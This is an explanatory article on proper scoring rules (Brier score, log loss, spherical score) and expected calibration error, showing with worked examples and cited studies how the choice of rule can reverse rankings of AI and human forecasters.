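# How the choice of scoring rule changes which AI system looks best calibrated

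## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and calibration

Language models and other AI systems can attach probabilities to their claims, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass or 90% confidence that an answer is right. A benchmark compares many of these probabilities with what turned out to be true and publishes one number per model. Which model ranks first sometimes depends on which standard metric the benchmark uses. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 23 models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of live prediction-market questions. Among the five representative models it highlights, GPT-5 ranked first by Brier score and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first by expected calibration error.

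Both results are correct because the two scores measure different properties of a set of forecasts. Most of the confusion about which system is "best calibrated" comes from this difference. Meteorologists faced the same problem long before language models were used to produce probabilities. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and that one of the main obstacles was agreeing on a scale of goodness. He proposed the scale now known as the Brier score.

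### Three scores for a single forecast

A binary forecast states the probability p, between 0 and 1, that an event will happen. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Three scoring rules rate the forecast by comparing p with y.

- **Brier score:** (p − y)²
- **Log loss:** −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not
- **Spherical score:** p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if the event happens, (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if it does not

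A system's score on a benchmark is its average score over all the questions. Lower is better for the Brier score and log loss, but higher is better for the spherical score. The square root in the spherical score is the Euclidean length of the vector (p, 1 − p), so the score is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, divided by that length. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the spherical score to psychology in the 1960s and the logarithmic rule to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

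Here is what the three give for a mild, a confident and a very confident forecast.

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | happens | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.832 |
| 0.6 | does not | 0.360 | 0.916 | 0.555 |
| 0.9 | happens | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | does not | 0.810 | 2.303 | 0.110 |
| 0.99 | happens | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 0.99 | does not | 0.980 | 4.605 | 0.010 |

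All three put the rows in the same order, from a confident forecast that comes true (best) to a very confident one that fails (worst), but the gaps between the rows differ. A failed forecast of 0.99 has twice the log loss of a failed 0.9, while its Brier score is only about a fifth higher. The Brier score cannot exceed 1 on any question, whereas log loss has no upper limit. A system that gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite average log loss, however good its other forecasts were.

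Published scores differ in sign and scale. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats every score as a reward, so higher is better, and adds up the squared errors for both outcomes ("happens" and "does not"). Its Brier score for a 0.6 forecast that comes true is therefore −0.32 instead of 0.16. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) notes that Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2 and the modern one from 0 to 1. These differences don't change how systems rank within one table, but they matter a lot when someone compares tables. A score of 0.30 on the older scale is equivalent to 0.15 on the newer one, which is respectable on many question sets, but a score of 0.30 on the newer scale is worse than the 0.25 a system would get by answering 50% to everything.

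### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the true probability of an event is q and a forecaster states p. The Brier score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives a better expected score than any other report. If a forecaster does not know the true probability, q stands for their own belief, and shading the report up or down cannot improve the score they expect. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the probability one believes gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one, so the Brier score is strictly proper. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses nearly the same proof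 to justify the scoring of its benchmark for AI forecasting agents.

Some sensible-looking scores do not reward honest forecasts. One example is the absolute error, |p − y|. If an event has a true probability of 0.6, an honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.40. Forecasters graded this way minimize their expected error by rounding every probability above one half up to 1.

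Accuracy, the share of questions on which the answer a forecaster rates likelier turns out right, has a milder defect. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasters of that same 60% event: Alice, who says 0.6, and Bob, who says 1. Both would pick "yes", so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer Alice. The Brier score favors Alice, whose expected score is 0.24 compared with Bob's 0.40. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because reporting an honest probability maximizes expected accuracy but so do many other reports.

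Log loss and the spherical score are also strictly proper, but each replaces (p − q)² with its own penalty for missing the true probability. Propriety determines which forecaster ranks first only when one of them knows the true probabilities, and none does on real benchmarks. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. They see no way to avoid this and advise choosing the rule to suit how the forecasts will be used.

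### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, and a single forecast cannot show it because the event either happens or does not.

Calibration is also easy to achieve. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that the overall frequency of an event is always a calibrated forecast of it, but not an informative one. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to separate events that are likely to happen from those that are not.

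A system can make bold forecasts without having any resolution. If it answers 0.01 or 0.99 at random, events happen equally often after either answer. Statisticians call boldness "sharpness", although some authors, including Bröcker, also use that word for resolution.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into parts that correspond to these ideas:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

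To compute the parts, group together all the questions that received the same forecast. Write p for the forecast in a group, o for the share of that group's events that happened, and b for the base rate, the share of all the events in the set that happened. Then

- uncertainty is b(1 − b);
- calibration error is the average of (p − o)² over the groups, each group counting in proportion to its size;
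- resolution is the average of (o − b)², with the same weights.

Murphy's own name for the calibration term was "reliability", which is awkward because a high value means an unreliable forecaster.

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.2 to four events, 0.6 to two and 0.9 to four, and five of the ten events happen.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap from forecast | Gap from base rate (0.5) |
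|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.012. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.050. Murphy's formula gives 0.25 + 0.012 − 0.050 = 0.212, which matches the average of the ten squared errors.

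Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers a more intuitive way to reach the same figures. The method replaces each of the system's forecasts with the frequency of the outcome among the questions that received that forecast, so 0.2 becomes 0.25, 0.6 becomes 0.5 and 0.9 becomes 0.75. This lowers the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.200, and the difference is the calibration error, the part of the score that comes from giving each group of questions the wrong probability. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.25. The difference between 0.25 and 0.200 is the resolution, which comes from sorting the questions into groups with different outcome frequencies. Correcting the probabilities can remove the calibration error but cannot improve the sorting.

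The uncertainty term depends on the questions, not the system. It is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when a tenth of them do. A Brier score of 0.12 is therefore good on the first set of questions, but on the second it is worse than forecasting the base rate every time. Two systems' raw scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts as the Brier score, measured in that score's own units. For the ten forecasts above, log loss is 0.693 (uncertainty) + 0.044 (miscalibration) − 0.105 (resolution) = 0.632. Any proper score therefore measures calibration and resolution together, so a system can make up for weakness in one with strength in the other. How much resolution it takes to offset a given miscalibration depends on the score. In this example, miscalibration cancels about a quarter of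 the gain from resolution under the Brier score and about two fifths under log loss.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers who want calibration alone usually report expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the forecasts into bins, commonly ten or so of equal width, and in each bin take the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. With the three groups of the table as bins,

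ECE = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.10.

Suppose a second system answers the same ten questions with 0.5 every time. Its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.25 against the first system's 0.212, its log loss is 0.693 against 0.632, and its spherical score is 0.707 against 0.763. All three proper scores rank the first system higher, while ECE ranks the second higher. This is a rank reversal, meaning that two measures put the same two systems in opposite orders on the same set of questions. The second system really is better calibrated, but it achieves this without distinguishing between the questions. Lane lists this first among seven weaknesses of ECE.

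Another weakness on that list is that ECE depends on how forecasts are binned. If all ten forecasts go into a single bin, the mean forecast is 0.56, the observed frequency is 0.50, and ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The gaps partly cancel because events forecast at 0.2 happened more often than stated, while those at 0.6 and 0.9 happened less often. If the forecasts instead differed very slightly and each had its own narrow bin, every observed frequency would be 0 or 1, and ECE would rise to about 0.36, even though the forecasts would be practically unchanged.

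Murphy's split has a related problem. It is exact only when all the forecasts in a group are equal, and AI systems often state values such as 0.62 and 0.67 that have to share a bin. Merging the table's 0.6 and 0.9 groups into one bin, with a mean forecast of 0.8, makes the three terms add up to 0.220 instead of 0.212. Siegert explains that the terms then describe a system that said 0.8 on all six of those questions. His method of correcting the forecasts and taking differences between scores still adds up exactly, because it still uses the original forecasts as they were stated. But with very narrow bins, the split stops being informative. Lane notes that when every forecast has its own group, resolution and uncertainty cancel, and the calibration term equals the whole Brier score.

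ECE and Murphy's calibration term both measure only calibration, but they can disagree about which system is better calibrated. ECE averages absolute gaps and Murphy's term averages squared gaps, which gives large gaps more weight, although a note in Yang and colleagues' paper equates the two measures. Suppose one system is off by 0.10 at every probability it states, and another is off by 0.30 on a quarter of its forecasts and exact on the rest. The second system is better by ECE (0.075 against 0.10) but worse by Murphy's term (0.0225 against 0.010).

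In question-answering tests, the system gives an answer and its confidence in it, and the "event" is that the answer is correct. Lane calls agreement between confidence and accuracy confidence calibration, or top-label calibration, and describes it as the most common form. The base rate is then the system's own accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero, though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Because each system is scored on its own answers, two systems that take the same test can have different uncertainty terms. The term is 0.24 for a system with 60% accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90%, so a Brier score on such a test depends heavily on the system's accuracy.

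### What "best calibrated" can mean

People use "best calibrated" to mean at least three different things, and the literature does little to distinguish them. Lane's review of 82 "calibration metrics", for example, lists the Brier score, log loss and the spherical score alongside ECE.

The literal meaning of "best calibrated" is **lowest calibration error**, which ECE or Murphy's calibration term measures, subject to the binning problems just described. This measure suits someone who already values a system's forecasts for other reasons and wants to know whether the probabilities need correcting. It is a poor sole basis for ranking systems, because a system can win by always forecasting the base rate.

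**Best proper score.** A benchmark that ranks models by Brier score or log loss and calls the top one "best calibrated" uses the phrase in this sense. Lane criticizes log loss because it "conflates accuracy and calibration", which is fair if the aim is to measure only calibration. Combining the two stops the constant forecaster from winning. But it also means that a well-informed, overconfident system can outrank a better calibrated, less informed one, and readers can't tell from the score alone which of the two ranked first.

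Users who want the **most trustworthy stated confidence** tend to want to know whether they can act on a forecast of 90%. An average over all forecasts answers that only in part. In the ten-forecast table the average gap is 0.10, but the events at 0.9 happened 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. Someone who paid 90 cents for a contract paying $1 if the event happened, for each event the system rated at 0.9, would have lost an average of 15 cents per contract. Yang and colleagues argue that low ECE matters most to decision makers who care about risk, and that such a person can do better with a well-calibrated forecaster even if its Brier score is much worse. That seems right, but ECE averages over forecasts the user may never act on, and it has no sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A user who acts only above some threshold needs the observed frequency of events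 above that threshold, which neither ECE nor any of the three proper scores reports.

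## Mathematical analysis: why proper scoring rules disagree

Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are websites where members of the public forecast world events. Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters with the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. Both rules are strictly proper, but this only guarantees that the true probability gets the best expected score. The two rules can still rank two forecasters differently when both miss the true probability.

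### Equal and opposite errors

The simplest case has one event and two forecasts that miss its true probability by the same amount, one too high and the other too low. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares how the three standard rules score such a pair. Log loss gives the better expected score to the less confident forecast, the spherical score gives it to the more confident one, and the Brier score rates the two equally. The less confident forecast is the lower of the two when the event is more likely than not, and the higher when it is less likely than not. If the true probability is exactly one half, all three rules rate the forecasts equally.

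Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9. The table gives the expected scores of four possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.0925 | 0.3360 | 0.9037 |
| 0.90 (true) | 0.0900 | 0.3251 | 0.9055 |
| 0.94 | 0.0916 | 0.3370 | 0.9045 |
| 0.95 | 0.0925 | 0.3457 | 0.9040 |

All three rules rank 0.90 first. The Brier score is the same for 0.85 and 0.95, but log loss is better for 0.85 and the spherical score is better for 0.95.

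If an event happens nine times in ten, a system that forecasts 0.95 instead of 0.85 gains a little when the event happens and loses more when it doesn't. The scoring rules disagree because they set different ratios between that penalty and that gain. Under the Brier score, the penalty is exactly nine times the gain (0.18 against 0.02), so the two forecasts score equally well in the long run. Under log loss, the penalty is 9.9 times the gain (1.099 against 0.111), so 0.85 scores better. Under the spherical score, the penalty is only 8.8 times the gain (0.1212 against 0.0138), so 0.95 scores better.

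Replacing 0.95 with 0.94, which is closer to the truth than 0.85 is, turns the tie into a rank reversal. The Brier and spherical scores both rank 0.94 first, while log loss still ranks 0.85 first. Machete proves that some range of forecasts always has this effect. In this example, the range runs from about 0.9385 to 0.95. The Brier and spherical scores disagree over a narrower range, from 0.95 to about 0.955, where the spherical score still ranks the more confident forecast above 0.85 even though its error is larger.

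On a single event, these reversals happen only when the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the true probability. If both are too low, or both too high, no proper rule gives a better expected score to the one further away. Machete shows this for log loss, and Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show it for proper rules in general. So log loss does not reward caution in itself. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.8 gets a better expected score under log loss than a forecast of 0.6.

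### Scores as weighted sums over decisions

We can explain these disagreements in general by looking at what people do with a forecast. Imagine a contract that costs t dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. A user who trusts the forecast p buys the contract when p is above t. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, the user loses t by buying a contract that pays nothing, or forgoes 1 − t by passing up one that pays. This loss is itself a score for the forecast, though a crude one, because all that matters about p is whether it is above t.

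Every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these crude scores over all prices t between 0 and 1. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, state the result in terms of the costs of misclassifying cases, and Ehm and colleagues trace it back to papers of 1966 and 1989. If w(t) is the weight on price t, the total loss is

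- ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, taken from p to 1, if the event happens;
- ∫ t w(t) dt, taken from 0 to p, if it does not.

Any non-negative weight gives a proper score, and the score is strictly proper if no interval of prices has zero weight.

When the event happens, the slope of a familiar score at t, divided by 1 − t, gives the weight w(t) behind that score. This is because a slight rise in the forecast from t makes the user buy the contract priced at t and avoid a loss of 1 − t, so the score must improve at the rate (1 − t)w(t).

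The Brier score for an event that happens is (1 − p)², which falls at the rate 2(1 − p) as p rises, so its weight is 2 at every threshold t. Log loss for the same event is −ln p, which falls at the rate 1/p, so its weight is 1/(t(1 − t)).

The spherical score takes a little more work. Write N for p² + (1 − p)², so that the score for an event that happens is p/√N. As p rises, √N changes at the rate (2p − 1)/√N, and the quotient rule gives the slope of the score as

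(N − p(2p − 1)) / N^(3/2) = (1 − p) / N^(3/2).

Dividing by 1 − p gives a weight of (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2). Machete's derivatives for the log and spherical rules contain the same two expressions, although he does not interpret them as weights on decisions.

Multiplying a score by a positive constant does not affect rankings, so only the shape of each weight curve matters. The next table scales each curve to equal 1 at a threshold of 0.5.

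| Threshold | Brier | Log loss | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2.78 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 25.25 | 0.36 |

The curves are symmetric, so 0.1 has the same weight as 0.9. The Brier curve is flat, the log loss curve is a U that rises without limit at both ends, and the spherical curve is a hump that falls to about a third of its peak height.

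These shapes explain Machete's results. When the true probability is 0.9, the contract is worth 90 cents on average. A user who relies on a forecast of 0.95 wrongly buys at prices between 90 and 95 cents, and one who relies on 0.85 wrongly refuses to buy at prices between 85 and 90 cents. Each mistake costs, on average, the difference between the price and 90 cents, so the two forecasts do equally badly under flat weights. Log loss puts more weight on prices above 90 cents than on those just below, so it scores the overconfident forecast worse, while the spherical score puts less weight there and scores the underconfident forecast worse.

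There are many proper scoring rules besides the three standard ones. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers) uses a family proposed by Buja and colleagues, in which the weight at threshold t is t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1). Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. Unequal parameters shift the emphasis to low or high probabilities, which none of the three standard rules does. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) included two rules from this family when training language models for *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it near one half.

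A rule can concentrate its weight too narrowly. Merkle and Steyvers describe the rule with α = 30 and β = 90 as "practically non-strict" because nearly all its weight lies around 0.25. It is strictly proper mathematically, but a forecaster who always says 0.85 and one who always says 0.5 get almost the same score.

### When every proper rule gives the same order

If one system does at least as well as another at every threshold, no choice of weights can rank it lower. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance and check for it with a plot they named the Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in the 1970s. The diagram plots each system's average loss against the threshold t. If one system's curve never rises above the other's, no proper rule ranks that system lower. If the curves cross, some proper rules rank the first system higher and others the second. The area under a curve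 is half the system's Brier score. For a finite set of questions, the curves need to be compared only at the probabilities the two systems stated and at the values just below them.

One of their examples does show dominance. They compared recession probabilities from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a poll of American economists, with those from a statistical model based on interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the survey had a lower loss than the model at every threshold, but the difference was statistically significant only at low thresholds.

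In a second example, Ehm and colleagues plotted the losses of ten forecasters on 21 yes-or-no questions, using artificial data that Merkle and Steyvers had built to resemble real forecasts. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 possible pairs. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others were each the sole best at some other thresholds.

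The diagram may not work for tests with several candidate answers. Ehm and colleagues explain that the reduction to a single row of thresholds does not appear to extend to events with three or more possible outcomes, because the proper rules for such events have no comparably simple set of building blocks. Rules still disagree on such events. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives a three-outcome example in which a forecast of 49%, 49% and 2% beats its rival on squared error but loses to it on a logarithmic measure.

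For some forecasters, all proper scoring rules agree on the order. If two forecasters each make perfect use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, a 2014 theorem of Holzmann and Eulert implies that the better-informed one has an expected score at least as good under every proper rule. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates this with simulated forecasts of how long something will last before it fails. Three forecasters had increasing amounts of information and used it perfectly, while two others had the fullest information but made their forecasts too pessimistic or too optimistic. Both strictly proper rules in the test ranked the forecasters as theory predicts. The linear score, which is improper, put the pessimist first.

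*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives three conditions that together ensure every proper scoring rule ranks two forecasters in the same order. One forecaster's information must include the other's, neither forecast may contain estimation error (the error that comes from fitting a model to limited data), and both models must be correctly specified, meaning that they have the right form for what they predict. If any condition fails, the order may depend on the rule. These results concern long-run averages; in a small sample, chance can also reorder forecasters.

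Patton illustrates each failure with forecasts of a numerical quantity. One example compares a model that has the right structure with a simpler one that leaves out useful data, both estimated from the latest 36 observations. The richer model has the lower loss under some valid loss functions and the higher loss under others. In another example, one forecaster sees a weak signal that varies all the time, and a second sees a strong signal that appears only in crises, 5% of the time. Both use their signals perfectly, but which forecaster is better still depends on the loss function.

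A probability version of the crisis example shows that rank reversals can occur even between perfectly calibrated systems. Suppose two such systems forecast the same 1,000 events, half of which happen. System A assigns a probability of 0.3 to 500 events and 0.7 to the other 500. System B assigns 0.5 to 850 events, 0.01 to 75 and 0.99 to the remaining 75.

| System | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected spherical score |
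|---|---|---|---|
| A: always moderately informed | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.762 |
| B: rarely but strongly informed | 0.214 | 0.598 | 0.750 |

The Brier and spherical scores rank A first, but log loss ranks B first. B is the bolder system, and it does better under log loss here because its extreme probabilities match the observed frequencies and log loss gives heavy weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. Log loss penalizes boldness only when the evidence does not support it, a condition that the common summary "log loss punishes boldness" omits.

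Few comparisons of AI systems can meet Patton's conditions. Developers train their models on different data, and there is no reason to think any of the models is correctly specified. Theory therefore does not guarantee that two systems will rank in the same order under a different scoring rule, although a Murphy diagram may show that they do for a particular set of forecasts.

Rescaling a score does not change how the systems rank, and neither does subtracting a baseline from each question's score, as long as all the systems answer the same questions. If a benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price on every question, every system's average falls by the market's average score. The results are easier to interpret, because a negative one means that the system beat the market, but the subtraction cannot create or remove a disagreement between scoring rules about the ranking.

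Subtracting the market's score from each system's score can change the ranking when systems answer different questions. Suppose one system scores 0.05 on an easy question where the market scored 0.04, and another scores 0.20 on a hard question where the market scored 0.24. The first system has the better raw score, but the second ranks higher after subtraction because it did better relative to the market. This adjustment is useful because it makes some allowance for difficulty. Dividing each question's score by the market's can change the ranking even when all systems answer the same questions, because it gives some questions more weight than others.

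### Arguments for each rule

The ranking can depend on the scoring rule, so an evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the scores can influence who wins. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends fixing the rule before looking at the data and telling the forecasters what it is. Patton goes further and asks survey designers to name one specific loss function, so that forecasters with imperfect models can tune their models to it. Neither recommends a particular rule. If the evaluator knows how much harm different mistakes would do to the people who will use the forecasts, the rule should reflect that. More often, nobody knows or the harm differs between users, and the evaluator has to choose a rule based on general arguments.

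The main formal argument for log loss is that it is local, meaning the score depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) cites a 1966 proof that log loss is the only proper rule with this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how a forecaster spreads the remaining probability over the wrong answers. Suppose that on a question with four options, one student gives 50% to the right answer and 50% to a single wrong one, while another gives 45% to the right answer and divides the rest equally among the other three. The second student gets the better Brier score (0.403 against 0.500, adding the squared errors over all four options) and the better spherical score (0.817 against 0.707), despite giving the right answer a lower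 probability. Bickel thinks students would find this unfair. One could reply that the second student was less wrong because they didn't favor any one false answer, but that would be hard to defend in an exam. The argument for log loss doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, because one probability fixes the other and all three rules are local.

Log loss also has a direct meaning in betting. Suppose a market prices "yes" at m and "no" at 1 − m, and a bettor splits all their money between the two in the proportions p and 1 − p, where p is a system's forecast. If the event happens, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m. The logarithm of p/m is ln p − ln m, which is the market's log loss minus the system's. With a forecast of 0.8, a price of 0.6 and an event that happens, wealth grows by a third. Over many such bets at the same prices, the bettor who follows the system with the lower log loss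 ends up richer. Merkle and Steyvers describe the rule as representing a "Kelly bettor", someone who values money on a logarithmic scale. The argument is weaker for users who bet differently. If someone buys a single contract whenever the forecast exceeds the price, the size of the gap doesn't affect their profit.

The usual objection to log loss is that it has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh all of a system's other forecasts. Machete replies that giving zero probability to something possible is bad practice. That is a fair answer for forecasts of exactly zero, but it does not establish how much larger the penalty should be for a forecast of 0.001 than for one of 0.01 when the event happens.

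The Brier score penalizes a single answer by at most 1, and it penalizes errors of equal size equally in either direction. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten called a related property neutrality: the expected extra penalty for saying r when the true probability is p should equal the extra penalty for saying p when the true probability is r. He thought a rule should not treat one kind of error as worse than the other. Bickel reports Selten's proof that only the quadratic rule, which ranks forecasters as the Brier score does, has this property. Suppose one expert says 0.9, another says 0.99, and one of them is exactly right. Under the Brier score, the wrong expert's expected extra penalty is 0.0081 whichever expert it is. Under log loss, it is 0.144 if the bolder expert is wrong and 0.071 if the more cautious one is.

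Flat weights suit an evaluator who doesn't know which thresholds matter to users. Using them amounts to assuming that users face every price between $0 and $1 equally often. This is a poor assumption for users whose decisions depend mostly on small risks, because only 1% of the Brier score's weight lies below a threshold of 0.01.

**The spherical score.** Fewer people defend the spherical score. Like the Brier score, it is bounded. Both scores are also what the economist Daniel Friedman called effective, meaning that under some measure of distance, a forecast closer to the true probabilities always has a better expected score. For the spherical score, that distance is based on the angle between the forecast and the true probabilities. Friedman conjectured that log loss is not effective under any distance. Bickel notes Robert Nau's argument in reply that effectiveness is hard to justify as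 a requirement.

Machete recommends the spherical score for forecasts of extreme inflation, where an exaggerated probability could set off panic buying, and log loss for forecasts of drought, where too low a probability could leave water companies unprepared. This advice works only because both events are rare. Log loss favors the forecast nearer one half, which is the higher one for a rare event and the lower one for a likely event. If drought became more likely than not, log loss would favor underestimates of it, the opposite of what Machete wants. An evaluator who cares more about missed droughts than false alarms would do better with a rule that puts more weight on low thresholds, such as an asymmetric member of the beta family.

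Bickel adds that propriety assumes forecasters want the highest expected score, whereas people who dislike risk will shade their answers to avoid very bad scores. He assumed one standard form of risk aversion and scaled the rules so that certainty earned the same score under each, as did ignorance. Log loss then generally produced the least shading and the spherical score the most. The largest distortions were about 0.20 when the stakes were comparable to the amount a person could comfortably risk, and below 0.04 when they were a tenth as large. This matters for people whose grade or pay depends on the score, but it has little bearing on how to rank a fixed set of forecasts.

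### Rankings of human forecasters

Bickel also measured how much the choice of rule changes real rankings, using midterm exams from a Stanford graduate course in decision analysis. Each exam had 15 questions with four possible answers, students gave a probability to each answer, and the instructors graded them by the log score. Bickel rescored five years of exams from 1,030 students under the quadratic and spherical rules. The rank correlations between total scores were 0.991 for quadratic and log, 0.992 for spherical and log, and 0.997 for spherical and quadratic, where 1 means an identical order.

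The rules agreed less closely on single questions, where the correlation between quadratic and log rankings fell as low as 0.906. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class under the quadratic rule. These shifts occur because each question had four options. With two options, all three rules rank the answers to any single question in the same order, and rankings can differ only when scores are averaged over several questions.

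High correlations can also hide large changes for individuals. Bickel reexamined a 1970 weather-forecasting experiment by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, who had concluded that the rules led to essentially the same rankings. One of the 30 participants would have ranked 15 places higher under the spherical score than under the log score.

Merkle and Steyvers found far less agreement, even though they used yes-or-no questions, the type on which earlier work had found the three rules most alike. Ten people had answered the same 21 questions on a website that asked the public to forecast world events. The rank correlation between their Brier scores and log losses was only 0.15. The person ranked third by the Brier score came last by log loss because they had made extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Leaving that person out raises the correlation only to about 0.38. The person ranked first by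 a third rule, which emphasizes high-probability forecasts, was sixth by the Brier score.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Stanford's students knew that the log score would decide their grades, which gave them a strong reason to avoid the extreme answers that separate log loss from the other rules. Each year's class, about 200 students on average, also included strong and weak students who would rank in the same order under any sensible rule, which raises the correlation. With only ten people, by contrast, one or two bad misses can reorder the whole table. A leaderboard of leading AI systems may have far more questions than either study, which limits the effect of a single miss, but its top scores may also be close together, which makes them easier to reorder.

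Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 forecasters with the average of the crowd's forecasts on the questions each had answered. By Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%. The proportion stayed just above 80% for symmetric rules, including the standard Brier score and log loss. But under a strictly proper rule that mainly penalizes low forecasts for events that then happen, the average beat only 333 forecasters, or 53%.

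How often reversals occur among real AI systems depends on the systems and the questions, so it can't be derived mathematically. In the example of the 90% event, log loss and the Brier score disagree only if the bolder forecast falls in a range little more than 0.01 wide. The rules disagree about the calibrated systems A and B because the two systems are informed about different questions. We can find out how common these situations are only by scoring the same forecasts under several rules.

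## Calculations for rare events

Suppose a site has a 1% chance of flooding each year. Model A forecasts 0.1% and model B forecasts 2.5%. The table shows how much worse each model's expected score is than that of a perfect forecast of 1%. The ECE row gives the value that expected calibration error would approach as the number of such forecasts grows.

| Measure | A (0.1%) | B (2.5%) | Better model |
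|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.000081 | 0.000225 | A |
| Spherical score | 0.000041 | 0.000119 | A |
| ECE | 0.009 | 0.015 | A |
| Log loss | 0.0141 | 0.0060 | B |

A misses the true probability by 0.9 percentage points and B misses it by 1.5, so A has the smaller absolute error. But A's forecast is too low by a factor of 10, while B's is too high by a factor of only 2.5, so B has the smaller relative error. The Brier excess is the square of the absolute error. The spherical score depends on an angle that, for small probabilities, nearly equals the absolute error. For log loss, write q for the true probability and r for the forecast divided by q. When both probabilities are small, the expected excess is close to

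q(r − 1 − ln r),

which gives 0.0140 for A and 0.0058 for B. For a given q, only the ratio matters.

If the flood and both forecasts were ten times less likely, the same models would win, but the excess would fall about tenfold under log loss and a hundredfold under the Brier score. Errors on rare events therefore have little effect on an average Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster answers every rare-event question perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and its Brier score averages about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves its score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, so it averages about 0.10 and ranks first.

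Switching to log loss may not change that result. If the second forecaster gets its score of 0.15 from well-calibrated forecasts of 18% and 82%, its average log loss is 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the forecaster that is perfect on rare events. Reporting the rare questions separately would show the difference under either rule.

ECE can miss skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting, for each of 100 cardinals, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance has an ECE of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster has a worse ECE, about 0.010, but a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and a better log loss (0.032 against 0.056).

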